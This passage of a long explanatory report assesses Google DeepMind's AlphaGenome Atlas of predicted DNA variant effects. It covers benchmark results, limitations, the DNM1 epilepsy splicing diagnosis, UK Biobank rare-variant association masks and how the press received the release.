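| CADD | 0.52 | 0.029 |
| Enformer and AlphaGenome | 0.57–0.58 | about 0.034 |
| ChromBPNet, trained on open chromatin in the same kind of neuron | 0.58 | 0.064 |
| AlphaGenome's encoder with further training on the assay | 0.78 | 0.27 |

AlphaGenome's standard predictions were only slightly better than chance, and no better than those of Enformer, which is about four years older. This is partly because the researchers averaged the size of the predicted change over all 11 modalities and every cell type. An effect limited to neurons would barely change that average, which includes hundreds of tracks from other tissues. An Atlas user who looked only at neuron tracks might do better.

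The choice of variants also made the test hard. Salomon and colleagues had used Enformer to select most of the rare variants, favouring those with large predicted effects. Many of the variants without a measured effect were therefore ones that Enformer had got wrong. AlphaGenome was trained on similar data, so it probably makes some of the same mistakes.

AlphaGenome's predictions were also more accurate for more active elements. Most of the elements had almost no activity in these neurons. Among elements whose activity clearly differed from that of scrambled DNA, AlphaGenome's AUROC rose to about 0.61, and in the most active quarter of those it reached about 0.72. A prediction for a variant in a strongly active enhancer is therefore more reliable than one for a variant in DNA that is nearly silent in the cell type of interest. The active-allele scores in the Atlas can help distinguish these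 cases.

The most encouraging result is in the last row of the table. The researchers kept AlphaGenome's encoder unchanged, trained a new final stage on part of their own measurements, and tested it on the rest. The increase to 0.78 means that the encoder's description of a DNA sequence contains much more information about these variants than the averaged predictions do. However, the new final stage had the advantage of training on data from the same assay and cells as the test data. The Atlas provides only the standard predictions.

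### Effects that differ between cell types

Differences between cell types are harder to predict than a variant's average effect. Bjerregaard and colleagues examined both using reporter measurements of the same mutations in K562 leukaemia cells and HepG2 liver cancer cells. Across 128 regulatory elements, AlphaGenome's predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with each mutation's average effect in the two cell lines and 0.40 with the difference between its effects. Repeat measurements of the differences had a correlation of only about 0.6 with each other, so experimental noise accounts for some of the shortfall.

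AlphaGenome did better at distinguishing whole tissues. Its predicted activity for thousands of genes identified the right tissue out of 51 in 69% of cases, compared with 2% by chance. That was an easier test, because thousands of genes provide far more evidence than one variant, and AlphaGenome had trained on data from the same tissue collection.

*BEND 2.0* also includes a task similar to one a laboratory might need. Given a natural variant with a known effect, AlphaGenome's predictions of open chromatin in the matching cells were used to find another single-letter change in the same element, out of nearly 600, that would have the same effect. For 62% of the variants, at least one of the first ten suggestions matched the known effect within measurement error, compared with 38% for ten random picks. The predictions reduced the number of experiments needed, but the suggestions still had to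 be tested.

Given this result, and because chromatin effects shrink much more slowly with distance, a researcher studying an enhancer variant should probably look first at the predicted change in open chromatin at the variant itself. A small predicted change in a distant gene's RNA is probably weak evidence that the gene is unaffected.

### One change at a time, on one reference genome

The Atlas's SNV scores leave out combinations of variants, even though two variants can have a combined effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects:

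interaction = combined effect − (effect of first variant + effect of second variant)

The invented enhancer with two identical binding sites, from the discussion of motifs, is an extreme case. The effects of breaking each site alone add up to −1, but breaking both together has an effect of −8, so the interaction is −7. The Atlas would list both variants as nearly harmless.

A researcher can enter two changes at once into the live model, but AlphaGenome predicts poorly how they interact. Bjerregaard and colleagues tested it on 68,026 pairs of measurements. Each pair showed the effect of the same mutation in two versions of an element that differed at one other letter. AlphaGenome's predictions had a correlation of only 0.26 with the measured difference between the two effects. Using the difference measured in one cell line to predict the difference in the other gave 0.42. AlphaGenome did best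 when the two letters were within ten positions of each other.

Ignoring the predicted interactions between nearby variants lowered AlphaGenome's overall accuracy only slightly, from 0.528 to 0.521. For the average variant, the Atlas therefore loses little accuracy compared with running AlphaGenome with a nearby variant included. But this is partly because the model predicts interactions poorly, so real interactions could matter more than this small drop implies.

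Those measurements involved one extra difference in an element about 200 letters long. In *Genetic background shapes AI-predicted variant effects*, an April 2026 preprint, Schilder, Liu and colleagues compared the genomes of 3,819 people from around the world with the reference. A stretch of 524,000 letters typically had 541 differences. AlphaGenome's window is twice as long, so a real chromosome would typically differ from the Atlas's reference sequence at about a thousand places in each window.

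The team recalculated the effects of about 85,000 clinical variants on these people's own sequences, using SpliceAI, a relative of Borzoi and several protein models. Some variants looked harmful on one person's sequence but harmless on another's. For example, ClinVar lists one variant in *VHL*, a gene linked to inherited tumours, as pathogenic. A protein model rated it benign on the reference sequence but highly damaging on a version of the gene found in people of African ancestry. Splicing predictions varied less for pathogenic variants than for benign or uncertain ones, which is reassuring because splicing is what AlphaGenome predicts best.

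Schilder and colleagues tested models other than AlphaGenome, and they compared predictions with other predictions rather than with measurements. Since AlphaGenome predicts interactions so poorly, some of the shifts they found may also be errors. The study is good evidence that a score from one reference genome can be unrepresentative, but weaker evidence about which patients a variant would harm.

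The API can also score a variant entered at the wrong position without returning an error message. In the calibration study, C228T was once entered with its position in the previous reference genome, which is 115 letters away from its position in hg38. The API returned a score even though the stated reference allele doesn't occur at that position in hg38. Researchers therefore need to check the reference allele themselves before they run a variant.

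### Unmeasured cells and indirect effects

AlphaGenome can make predictions only for cell types and conditions that laboratories had measured, and most of its training data came from untreated cells. An enhancer that switches on only when an immune cell is exposed to bacteria may look inactive in every track. A variant that disables the enhancer would then have low scores across the Atlas, even if the variant weakens the response to infection.

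Salomon and colleagues found that existing annotations specific to excitatory neurons, the cell type in their assay, covered fewer than 3% of the elements that affected activity there. Some of the others may be inactive in a real neuron, because a reporter assay takes DNA out of its usual chromatin, but the researchers think the annotations are also incomplete.

More cell types would not solve the problem of indirect effects. If a variant halves the activity of the transcription factor gene *GATA1*, AlphaGenome may predict that drop correctly. But with less GATA1 protein in the cell, many other genes also become less active, and AlphaGenome misses most of these changes because the genes are on other chromosomes, outside its million-letter window.

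A wider window would not help either, because the amount of GATA1 protein isn't an input to the model. Each track reflects the protein levels in the cells the laboratory measured, and AlphaGenome's predictions in effect hold those levels fixed whatever the variant does. A researcher can look up the predicted fall in *GATA1* expression in the Atlas, but finding the later effects on other genes requires experiments that lower the amount of GATA1 in cells and measure how those genes respond.

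## The DNM1 epilepsy case

AlphaGenome predicts splicing better than it predicts most other processes, and the one diagnosis Google DeepMind described at the launch involves a splicing error. The patient had epileptic encephalopathy, a severe brain disorder that combines frequent seizures with delayed or lost development. Earlier DNA analysis had not found the cause. Kahn reports that Laura Covill and Anne O'Donnell-Luria of the Broad Institute, working with the GREGoR Consortium, used AVI to re-examine several unsolved cases. In this patient, the score led them to a single-letter change in an intron of the gene *DNM1*.

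### What the gene does

Nerve cells signal to each other across synapses by releasing chemicals from tiny sacs called vesicles. An emptied vesicle merges with the cell's outer membrane, so the cell has to keep pinching off new ones from that membrane. The *DNM1* gene carries the instructions for dynamin-1, the protein that pinches them off. Many copies of it form a spiral around the neck of a budding vesicle and cut the vesicle free.

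Researchers had linked *DNM1* to epilepsy years before the Atlas. *DNM1 encephalopathy* (von Spiczak, Helbig and colleagues, 2017) reported that 19 of 21 patients with mutations in the gene had one that neither parent carried. By April 2026, Harrison, Ganesan and colleagues had gathered data on 95 people for *DNM1-related disorder is characterized by recurrent variants and phenotypic homogeneity* (2026). They found that the same few mutations keep turning up and that the patients resemble one another. Typical symptoms are profound intellectual disability, weak muscle tone and seizures that drugs don't control. A suspicious variant in *DNM1* is therefore a much stronger lead in a child with this illness than a similar variant in a gene with no known link to epilepsy.

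### A variant near one exon and far from another

Cells can build *DNM1* RNA with either of two exons, 10a and 10b, which lie about 1,600 letters apart. The standard reference version of the gene contains 10b, but 10a is the main version in the cortex of children, according to *De novo variants affecting DNM1 exon 10a cause severe developmental and epileptic encephalopathy*, a conference abstract. In that study, all ten patients whose variants affected exon 10a had severe disease, while one patient with a variant in exon 10b had a much milder form.

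The variant that AVI picked out replaces a G with an A at position 128,225,994 of chromosome 9. In the standard version of the gene, this position is deep inside an intron, 1,605 letters past the end of exon 10b. In the brain version, it is only 41 letters before the start of exon 10a.

This difference can mislead anyone who checks only the standard version. GeneBe, a website that classifies variants automatically, uses that version by default and rates the computer evidence on this variant as strongly benign. It had no splicing prediction for the variant, so the rating reflects missing information as much as evidence of safety. Users can switch to the brain version but would need a reason to do so.

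### How one letter adds 13 amino acids

Nearly all human introns end with the letters AG. The reference sequence has GG at the 41st and 40th letters before exon 10a, and changing the first G to A creates an AG. If the cell treats this new AG as the end of the intron, the exon starts 39 letters early. The extra letters add 13 amino acids to the protein, as AlphaGenome predicted. Because 39 is a multiple of three, the rest of the protein is unchanged.

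The splicing machinery uses a new AG only if the letters in front of it are also suitable, usually a run rich in C's and T's. In random DNA, one pair of neighbouring letters in 16 is AG, and cells don't splice at most of them. A model therefore has to predict from the surrounding sequence whether the new site would work.

Two variants already found in patients create false splice sites in the same short stretch. *A recurrent de novo splice site variant involving DNM1 exon 10a* (Parthasarathy, Ruggiero and colleagues, 2022) describes one of them. The other is listed in LOVD, a public database of variants, as *Variant #0000908423* (2022).

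| Change | Position on chromosome 9 | Letters before exon 10a | Letters added to the RNA | Amino acids added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to G (LOVD entry) | 128,225,989 | 46 | 45 | 15 |
| G to A (found with AVI) | 128,225,994 | 41 | 39 | 13 |
| G to A (Parthasarathy and colleagues) | 128,226,027 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The first change supplies the G of a new AG, so the exon starts at the next letter. The other two supply the A, so the exon starts two letters after the change. Based on the genetic code, the AVI variant should add 13 amino acids, 12 of which match the last 12 of the 15 in the LOVD entry.

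These cases support the diagnosis, because patients with nearly the same molecular error had the same kind of disease. They also show that AVI did not uncover a new disease gene or a new way for *DNM1* to fail. Someone who already suspected *DNM1* and knew these reports could have looked for variants in this stretch without the Atlas.

### Why one faulty copy is enough

Parthasarathy and colleagues concluded that the two-amino-acid insertion has a dominant-negative effect, meaning that the faulty protein interferes with the normal protein made from the other copy of the gene. Dynamin-1 is vulnerable to this because its molecules work in groups. If half of the dynamin-1 molecules in a cell were faulty and they joined at random, only one in 16 groups of four would contain no faulty molecules (½ × ½ × ½ × ½).

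The 13-amino-acid insertion falls at the same place in the protein as in the earlier cases and probably does damage in the same way. The laboratory work on the new variant measured splicing but did not test whether neurons could still form vesicles, so the inference that it impairs vesicle formation is based on its similarity to those cases.

### From the score to the mechanism

Splicing accounted for 69% of the variant's AVI score. The splicing input uses the largest effect in any tissue, so a splicing change confined to the brain counted in full.

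The attribution showed only that splicing was the main reason for the score. Covill and her colleagues needed the underlying AlphaGenome predictions to see that the variant created a false splice site in the brain version of DNM1 and lengthened the protein. This prediction was specific enough to test, down to the number of extra amino acids.

### Why RNA from blood had been inconclusive

RNA sequencing can reveal a splicing error directly because it shows where each exon begins in the joined RNA. But it works only if the sampled cells make the affected RNA. Blood cells make very little RNA containing the part of *DNM1* that this variant alters, so earlier sequencing of RNA from blood had not settled the question.

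Suppose 40 RNA fragments from a brain sample extend into exon 10a, but only one from a blood sample does. If both copies of the gene are equally active and the faulty one always uses the false site, about 20 of the brain fragments will contain the extra letters. The blood fragment has an even chance of coming from the healthy copy, so a normal blood result would be very weak evidence against the fault.

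The problem is common in disorders of brain development because doctors can rarely take brain tissue from a living child. *Joint, multifaceted genomic analysis enables diagnosis of diverse, ultra-rare monogenic presentations* lists this problem among the limits of RNA sequencing for diagnosis. RNA sequencing can also miss RNA that cells destroy soon after making it. A prediction from DNA does not require a tissue sample, so it can suggest where to look when doctors cannot sample the relevant cells.

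### The splicing screen

To test the prediction, the Atlas team mutated 265 letters of *DNM1* and directly measured how often five cell lines used the alternative splice sites with each of 796 variants. That is about enough to cover every possible SNV in the stretch, which has 795. Cell lines differ in the proteins that control splicing, so it makes sense to test several.

The screen confirmed the effect of the patient's variant and, according to Google DeepMind, also found nearby variants with similar effects. If another child with epilepsy has one of these variants, the laboratory will already have a measurement of its effect on splicing.

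According to Switzerland Omics, the team also used the screen to compare how well splicing models ranked variants that changed splicing above those that didn't. Pangolin's AUPRC was 0.939 and SpliceAI's was 0.940, while AlphaGenome's merged splicing score and the splicing part of the AVI score each reached 0.943.

These scores are all very good unless most of the variants changed splicing. If 100 of the 796 did, for example, a random order would score about 0.13. But the 0.003 gap between AlphaGenome and SpliceAI is too small to matter. In that example, moving one variant that didn't change splicing about 20 places up the list could produce a gap of that size.

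The near tie makes sense because everything needed to recognise this error is close to the variant. SpliceAI's 50-letter range includes both the false splice site and the normal start of exon 10a, so AlphaGenome's million-letter window adds little here. The result agrees with the outside test on inherited eye diseases, in which Shitik and colleagues found no significant difference among the same three tools.

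Unlike SpliceAI, AlphaGenome makes separate predictions for each tissue, and these help explain why blood was the wrong tissue to examine. But researchers had already established that exon 10a matters most in the brain.

### Why the variant had been missed

If older tools predict splicing in this stretch equally well, AVI probably helped by bringing the variant to the researchers' attention. Laboratories often begin with coding DNA and the letters right beside the exons, and they may run a splicing tool only on variants that pass this first filter. AVI scores all variants on a single scale, so a change far from any exon in the standard version of the gene can be ranked against all the others.

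The screen doesn't show whether SpliceAI would also have identified the variant. It compared variants within 265 letters of one gene, while a search of a patient's genome has to pick the variant out from thousands of candidates. A variant can rank near the top of its own stretch and still fall below a laboratory's genome-wide cut-off. The fairest comparison would be to rank all of this patient's variants with AVI, SpliceAI and CADD and check the *DNM1* variant's position in each ranking. The case is therefore better evidence for the value of ranking variants across the whole genome on one scale than for an advance in splicing prediction.

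Older tools can give high scores to variants of this kind. *Advances in PMP22 sequence variant-associated hereditary neuropathy with liability to pressure palsies* discusses a variant nearly 3,000 letters inside an intron of *PMP22*, a gene for a protein in the insulation around nerves. SpliceAI scored it 0.74, well above the usual lenient cut-off of 0.2. The variant makes cells include 97 letters of intron in the RNA, which introduces an early stop codon.

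### What "likely pathogenic" required

After the experiments, the variant's classification changed to likely pathogenic. Under the 2015 American standards, this means specialists are more than 90% certain that a variant causes disease. They classify variants by combining pieces of evidence, and a later version of the system gives each piece points. A total of 6 to 9 points makes a variant likely pathogenic, and 10 or more makes it pathogenic. A variant with 0 to 5 points is of uncertain significance.

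A hypothetical splicing variant in a known epilepsy gene might score as follows:

| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| No one in large population databases carries the variant | 1 |
| The patient's symptoms closely match the disease linked to the gene | 1 |
| Computer tools predict a splicing error | 1 |
| A well-controlled experiment shows the splicing error | 4 |

The experiment raises the total from 3, which would leave the variant classified as uncertain, to 7. Specialists might drop the point for the computer prediction once a laboratory has measured the same effect, to avoid counting it twice, but the remaining 6 points would still be enough to classify the variant as likely pathogenic. Proof that neither parent carries the variant could add up to 4 more points and raise the classification to pathogenic.

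So even a perfect computer score can contribute only a little to this kind of classification. AVI was useful for choosing which experiment to do. According to the review of *PMP22*, a rare intronic variant is likewise insufficient evidence on its own.

Family evidence also supports the *PMP22* variant. Of nine carriers in two families, the seven with one copy had the typical, milder nerve disease, and the two with two copies had a severe form. Such evidence is hard to get for *DNM1* because most patients with severe childhood epilepsy have a new mutation and few go on to have children. Stronger evidence for the *DNM1* variant would more likely come from unrelated patients with the same change. For the variant that adds two amino acids, LOVD's *Variant #0000904730* (2022) already lists 11 reports.

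A diagnosis like this can also matter for treatment, because some splicing errors are possible targets for antisense oligonucleotides, short synthetic strands that attach to RNA and can block a false splice site. Finding the variant is only the first step towards designing such a drug, which would also have to reach the patient's brain cells and work safely there.

### One success among several cases

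The *DNM1* result is a success because the researchers confirmed a specific prediction in the laboratory, but it doesn't show how often AVI would solve a case. Kahn said only that "several" cases were re-examined, and one diagnosis from five patients would be far more impressive than one from 50. Google DeepMind also had good reason to choose its clearest example for the announcement. The gene was already well known, the symptoms fitted, and the error was of the type AlphaGenome predicts best. An enhancer variant in an unfamiliar gene would be much harder to find and confirm.

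Covill and O'Donnell-Luria also contributed to the Atlas paper, so this was not an independent trial. The retrospective GREGoR test gives a better idea of how often AVI ranks a known cause highly, though it covers only cases already solved. A trial on unsolved cases would need to choose its patients in advance, give their data to both teams using AVI and teams using existing tools, and count the diagnoses that experiments later confirmed.

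## The UK Biobank search for rare non-coding associations

Gareth Hawkes, a geneticist at the University of Exeter, used the Atlas to look for rare non-coding variants that affect traits in the general population. His data came from UK Biobank, which has whole genomes for 490,640 volunteers (*Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants*, 2025). About 54,000 of them also have measurements of thousands of blood proteins.

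Blood protein levels are a good trait to start with because many non-coding variants act by changing how much protein a gene makes. Researchers also know which gene makes each protein, so they can concentrate on the DNA around it.

### Why researchers test rare variants in sets

A variant with an allele frequency below 0.1% has at most 108 copies among 54,189 people, and many have only one or two. Gayoso and colleagues note that studies linking variants to molecular measurements lack statistical power for rare variants.

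Researchers usually rescale protein levels so that the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people differ, is 1. The evidence that a rare variant affects a protein is then roughly:

z = effect in SD × √(number of carriers)

If a variant lowers a protein's level by 1 SD, a large effect, and four people carry it, its z-score is 1 × √4 = 2. Chance alone gives a z-score at least that far from zero in about one test in 20, so the P value is about 0.05. That is very weak evidence in a study with a hundred million tests. With 40 carriers, the z-score would be 6.3 and the P value about 3 in 10 billion.

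If ten such variants lie near the gene, with four carriers each, a researcher can test them as one set and get the 40 carriers. But nobody knows in advance which ten to choose. Suppose the region also contains 90 harmless variants with four carriers each. The full set has 400 carriers and an average effect of only 0.1 SD, so its z-score is 0.1 × √400 = 2, no higher than for one of the ten tested alone.

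A mask, the rule that decides which variants enter a set, can reduce this dilution, but it also has to keep most of the active variants. If a mask kept five of the ten active variants and one harmless one, the set would have 24 carriers with an average effect of 0.83 SD. The z-score would be 4.1, above 2 but well below 6.3.

### Burden tests, SKAT and ACAT

The sum above is a simple burden test, which treats the variants in a set as interchangeable. It works best when they change the trait in the same direction by similar amounts. If half of them raise a protein's level and half lower it, the effects cancel.

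SKAT, the sequence kernel association test, squares the variants' results before adding them, so opposite effects do not cancel. ACAT, the aggregated Cauchy association test, combines the variants' P values so that the smallest dominate. It can therefore detect a set in which only one or two variants have an effect.

Three invented sets of four variants show the difference. The calculation assumes that the variants have equal numbers of carriers and that people inherit them independently.

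| z-scores of the four variants | Burden P | SKAT P | ACAT P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.000000002 | 0.0000003 | 0.003 |
| 3, 3, −3, −3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | 0.003 |
| 6, 0.7, −0.7, 0.7 | 0.0008 | 0.0000001 | 0.000000008 |

Each test gives the lowest P value for one of the three patterns. Researchers rarely know which pattern to expect, so they often run all three tests and combine the results in a fourth, called ACAT-O.

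### The 2025 search

Hawkes, Chundru and colleagues had already searched the same protein data without the Atlas, in *Whole-genome sequencing analysis identifies rare, large-effect noncoding variants and regulatory regions* (2025). They looked within a million letters of each protein's gene and grouped the non-coding variants by position in or near a gene, by known regulatory regions, and by overlapping windows of 2,000 letters. They limited some groups to variants at conserved positions or with high scores from JARVIS, AstraZeneca's score for non-coding DNA.

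The UK Biobank search found 357 independent associations, each between a set of rare non-coding variants and a protein. In 74 of these, no single variant was statistically significant on its own, so only testing the variants as a set could have found the association.

Only ten of the 357 associations (2.8%) were strongest in a burden test, compared with 38.6% for sets of coding variants. Coding variants have more uniform effects. Dhindsa and colleagues (2023), in *Rare variant associations with plasma protein levels in the UK Biobank*, tested variants that cut a protein short, and 99.4% of the 691 genes with an association had lower protein levels. Of the rare non-coding variants that Hawkes and colleagues identified individually, about 65% lowered the protein level and the rest raised it. Hawkes and colleagues suspected that many variants in their non-coding sets had no effect, and predicted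 that better annotation would reveal more associations.

### Adding the Atlas masks

The Atlas analysis tests that prediction. Switzerland Omics reports that it covered the levels of 2,028 blood proteins in up to 54,189 participants, and variants with a frequency below 0.1%. The researchers filtered conventional non-coding sets to keep only the variants in the top 1% of AlphaGenome or AVI predictions. They then ran the same kinds of test as before with REGENIE, a standard program.

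The Atlas masks increased the number of independent rare non-coding associations by 22%. The count is limited to independent associations because neighbouring sets often share variants, so one real effect can appear several times. In the 2025 study, the researchers took the strongest set for each protein, adjusted for all its variants, and tested the other sets again, repeating this until no other set passed. They also adjusted for common variants and for every coding variant in the protein's own gene, so that the effect of a damaged protein sequence wouldn't be mistaken for a regulatory effect.

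In a stricter version of the Atlas analysis, the team also adjusted for individual low-frequency and rare variants already known to affect protein levels. This left 241 associations, of which 177 (73%) came from Atlas masks.

If the conventional masks find 100 associations and adding the Atlas raises the total to 122, the net gain is 22 out of 122, or 18%. The 73% is therefore not the share of associations that only the Atlas could find. Although the two published figures come from different stages of the analysis, the gap between them suggests that conventional masks could also detect many of the 177 associations, with an Atlas mask giving the stronger result.

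With the Atlas sets, fewer associations depended on ACAT, and more were strongest in burden tests or SKAT. The team took this to mean that these sets contained a higher proportion of variants with real effects, consistent with the dilution argument. But part of the shift could come from the sets being smaller. When a mask leaves a single variant, all three tests give essentially the same result, so ACAT loses its advantage.

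### *PLA2G7*, from 526 variants to four

The clearest example is *PLA2G7*, the gene for an enzyme that travels in the blood attached to cholesterol particles. Switzerland Omics reports three results for the region upstream of the gene:

| Variants in the set | Number | Best test | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rare variants | 526 | ACAT-O | 1.10 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Those with high JARVIS scores | 33 | ACAT-O | 3.59 × 10⁻¹¹ |
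| Top 1% by AVI | 4 | Burden | 1.74 × 10⁻¹³ |

The unfiltered set missed the study's threshold, though only narrowly if that threshold was close to the 8.71 × 10⁻⁹ that the Exeter team used in 2025. The JARVIS set passed easily, so AVI wasn't needed to find the *PLA2G7* association. AVI lowered the P value by a further factor of about 200 and reduced the list from 33 candidates to four.

The burden test estimated that carriers of the four variants had on average 1.73 SD less of the protein, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 4th percentile. The P value corresponds to a z-score of about 7.4, which implies about 18 carriers, or (7.4/1.73)². The result therefore probably rests on fewer than 20 carriers among 54,000 people.

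That explains why the unfiltered set did badly in a burden test. If the 526 variants had three carriers each on average, there would be 1,578 carriers, about 18 of whom would have a variant with an effect. The z-score would be 18 × 1.73/√1,578, or 0.8, which is indistinguishable from chance. ACAT-O did better on the unfiltered set because it can work even when most of the variants have no effect.

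The AVI mask was much stricter than the JARVIS mask, keeping 0.8% of the variants rather than 6.3%, so the table doesn't compare the scores alone. The team could have compared them more directly by testing the four variants with the highest JARVIS scores. JARVIS would probably still be at a disadvantage, since it gives only one score per position.

The four variants may also contribute unequally to the average. If one had 15 of the 18 carriers, the average would mostly reflect that variant.

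A large change in a protein's level does not necessarily affect health. Google DeepMind describes the gene PLA2G7 as linked to ageing, and high levels of the enzyme it encodes are associated with heart disease. But darapladib, a drug that blocks the enzyme, did not reduce heart attacks in two large trials.

### *EGLN1* and body mass index

Hawkes also found regulatory variants that affect levels of EGLN1, a protein that cells use to sense oxygen. EGLN1 marks another protein, HIF, for destruction when oxygen is plentiful. If oxygen runs low, HIF builds up and switches on genes that help the body cope, including one that increases red blood cell production. A variant that lowers EGLN1 could therefore trigger part of this response even at sea level.

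The blood measurement is a less direct guide for EGLN1 than for PLA2G7. Cells secrete PLA2G7 into the blood, while EGLN1 works inside cells, and the small amount in plasma may depend partly on how much leaks out. In 2025, Hawkes and colleagues found that associations in enhancers were more concentrated among secreted and signal proteins than among others, and they gave such leakage as a likely reason for the difference.

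Hawkes then used the Atlas to scan hundreds of millions of non-coding variants for links to body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. He kept the top 1%, a few million variants, and identified 19 regions. In the University of Exeter's *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), he compares the filtering to shrinking a haystack to make the needle easier to find.

BMI is much harder to study than a protein level. Thousands of variants across the genome affect it, along with diet and exercise, so there is no single gene to search around, and most effects are small. At the 2025 threshold, a set of variants needs about 11 carriers if they differ from non-carriers by an average of 1.73 SD. It needs about 3,300 if the average difference is 0.1 SD, which for BMI is about 1.4 kilograms in a person of average height. Finding that many carriers requires far more participants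 than the protein study had.

Google DeepMind gives no figure for the same scan without the Atlas filter, so the 19 regions can't be counted as a gain the way the 22% can. They also have no obvious target gene. A region linked to PLA2G7 protein levels probably acts on the *PLA2G7* gene, but a region linked to BMI might act on any nearby gene, and might do so in the brain, fat or another tissue. Google DeepMind presents the regions as candidates for further study.

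### From association to mechanism

The protein analysis avoids some of the problems with ClinVar. It doesn't rely on specialists' opinions, and neither AlphaGenome nor AVI was trained on these protein measurements. Every variant in the sets is rare, so AVI can't do well just by recognising common variants as harmless.

Switzerland Omics, whose author has worked with these tests for almost a decade, likes the analysis but points out that an association with a set of variants does not directly validate the predicted mechanism of any one of them. For example, AlphaGenome might predict that a variant weakens an enhancer in the liver when it actually disturbs the start of transcription in immune cells. The variant would still get a high score, enter the set and strengthen the association, even though the predicted mechanism was wrong.

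AVI's inputs include conservation, so it could pick the right variants even without AlphaGenome. The 2025 results are some evidence against this. Of the 357 associations, 18 appeared only with a mask for highly conserved positions and 16 only with the JARVIS mask, about 5% each. The Atlas masks' 22% is considerably higher, although the two analyses differ in other ways. Retraining AVI without its ten AlphaGenome features would directly test how much of the gain depends on them.

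In 2025, among associations near a protein's own gene, the most over-represented sets were those at predicted splice sites in introns, with odds about 30 times higher than for other sets, and those in the 5′ UTR, with odds about six times higher. The Atlas masks might gain most of their 22% in these regions, where AlphaGenome is also most reliable. If so, the result would be weak evidence about distant enhancers.

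Comparing directions of effect would be a better test of mechanism. For each set of variants with a clear burden result, the protein's level is either higher or lower in carriers, and AlphaGenome predicts whether each variant raises or lowers the gene's RNA. If the predicted mechanisms are right, the two directions should usually agree. Agreement just above 50% wouldn't be enough, because always guessing "down" would be right for about 65% of rare non-coding variants, judging by the 2025 study. AVI probably discards the direction of each change, in which case it can't be tested this way.

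Researchers could test the four *PLA2G7* variants further by editing each one into macrophages, immune cells that produce much of the enzyme, and measuring the gene's RNA. Four variants is a reasonable number for this experiment, while 33 would be a lot of work and 526 would need a large screen.

A top-1% mask treats a variant just inside the cut-off as fully relevant and one just outside it as irrelevant. *BayesRVAT enhances rare-variant association testing through Bayesian aggregation of functional annotations* (2025) presents a test that combines several annotations and estimates how much each one matters for a particular gene and trait. Using the Atlas's separate features as annotations might help researchers see whether splicing, chromatin or conservation accounts for an association. The method was designed for variants within genes, so they would first have to adapt it to regulatory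 regions.

### Extra masks and false positives

Every new mask adds tests, and each test can produce a false positive. In the 2025 study, Hawkes and colleagues ran about 124 million set tests. They set their threshold at 8.71 × 10⁻⁹, the lowest P value that any set produced for 20 randomly generated traits, which can't have a genetic cause. At that threshold, about one of 124 million independent tests would pass by chance, compared with the 357 associations they found.

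If the Atlas masks doubled the number of tests and the threshold stayed the same, chance would add about one more false positive. A 22% increase on a total of 357 would be about 79, so false positives from extra tests can't account for much of the gain. *PLA2G7* also passes the 2025 threshold by a factor of about 50,000.

It is harder to say how much of the gain is specific to the Atlas. Many real associations probably lie just short of the threshold, as the unfiltered *PLA2G7* set did, and almost any sensible new mask would push some of them over it. The most informative comparison would build the same number of masks from CADD or GPN-Star scores, with the same 1% cut-off, and count the associations each adds.

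Gaps in the sequencing can produce false results that no P value threshold removes. If a variant with a strong effect lies in a stretch of DNA that the sequencing machines read badly, researchers can't adjust for it, so neighbouring variants that people tend to inherit with it look like separate causes. In 2025, the protein CD177 appeared to have 49 independent signals, the most of any protein, but part of its gene had almost no usable sequence. Hawkes and colleagues concluded that over half of their initial single-variant signals might be such artefacts, and they kept only 1,026 proteins for the rest of the study.

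The Atlas analysis covers 2,028 proteins, about twice as many. Some of its associations may have this problem, unless the team found another way to deal with poorly sequenced genes. The problem should affect conventional and Atlas masks alike, so it casts more doubt on individual findings than on the 22% comparison.

### Replication and ancestry

The usual safeguard is to repeat the analysis in a different group of people. The Exeter team couldn't do this in 2025 because they didn't have access to a comparable dataset. Google DeepMind and the University of Exeter don't mention a replication in announcing the new results.

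*Exome sequencing and analysis of 454,787 UK Biobank participants* (2021) reports that 81% of the rare coding associations that could be properly tested in an independent group were confirmed. Associations with sets of non-coding variants may be confirmed less often, since it is harder to choose the right variants, but the *PLA2G7* effect is large enough to check in a fairly small study. If the four variants were as common elsewhere as in UK Biobank, 10,000 people would include about three carriers. With an effect of 1.73 SD, three carriers would give a z-score of about 3, which is convincing for a single association chosen in advance.

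Another population may not have the same four variants, but a set test can still work because the mask can be applied to whatever rare variants that population has in the region. If a different group of top-1% variants upstream of *PLA2G7* also lowered the protein's level, this would be better evidence for the mask than finding the original four again.

For BMI, large replication groups are easier to find because doctors routinely measure height and weight. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* (2026) tested single variants and sets of variants for three body measurements and included a separate replication analysis. A similar replication analysis could test the 19 regions.

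Ancestry is the larger gap, because all 46,362 people in the 2025 discovery analysis had European ancestry. The team also tested single variants in a South Asian and an African ancestry group of about 1,000 people each. The effects correlated with those in the European group at 0.80 for the South Asian group and 0.66 for the African group. These correlations are encouraging, but a group of 1,000 people has on average only two copies of a variant with a frequency of 0.1%, and the team didn't run the set tests in these two groups.

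The Atlas analysis's figure of 54,189 matches the total number of participants with usable protein data, so the analysis may include people of every ancestry. Even then, more than 85% of them would be European. A pooled analysis also can't show whether a mask works equally well for the other participants, because the European participants largely determine the result. AVI's training data have the same imbalance, so its masks may also let in more harmless variants from poorly sampled populations.

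## How scientists and the press received the release

Nature's *DeepMind's new genome 'atlas'* (2026) and Kahn's article for Fortune appeared on 8 September 2026, the day of the release. Scientific American covered the Atlas that week. Technology sites concentrated on speed and access. *Google's map of every possible DNA typo* (Constantin, 2026) suggested that the Atlas could speed up research on rare diseases. *Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome Atlas maps all 9 billion possible human DNA changes* (Wheatley, 2026) noted that researchers no longer need to write code to see AlphaGenome's predictions.

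Much of this coverage drew on a press briefing by Google DeepMind. Pushmeet Kohli told reporters that the Atlas continues the work of the Human Genome Project, which finished its sequence in 2003. "We bought the book", he said, but added that nobody understood how to read it. He described the Atlas as the first comprehensive map of human variation that anyone can open in a browser. That is true of predicted effects in particular tissues, but geneticists have been able to look up a CADD score for every single-letter change for more than ten years.

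### Who commented

Several of the scientists who praised the Atlas had helped to make it.

| Person | Institution | Connection with the Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Pushmeet Kohli and Žiga Avsec | Google DeepMind | Lead the company's science research and its genomics work |
| Gareth Hawkes | University of Exeter | Contributor; ran the UK Biobank analysis |
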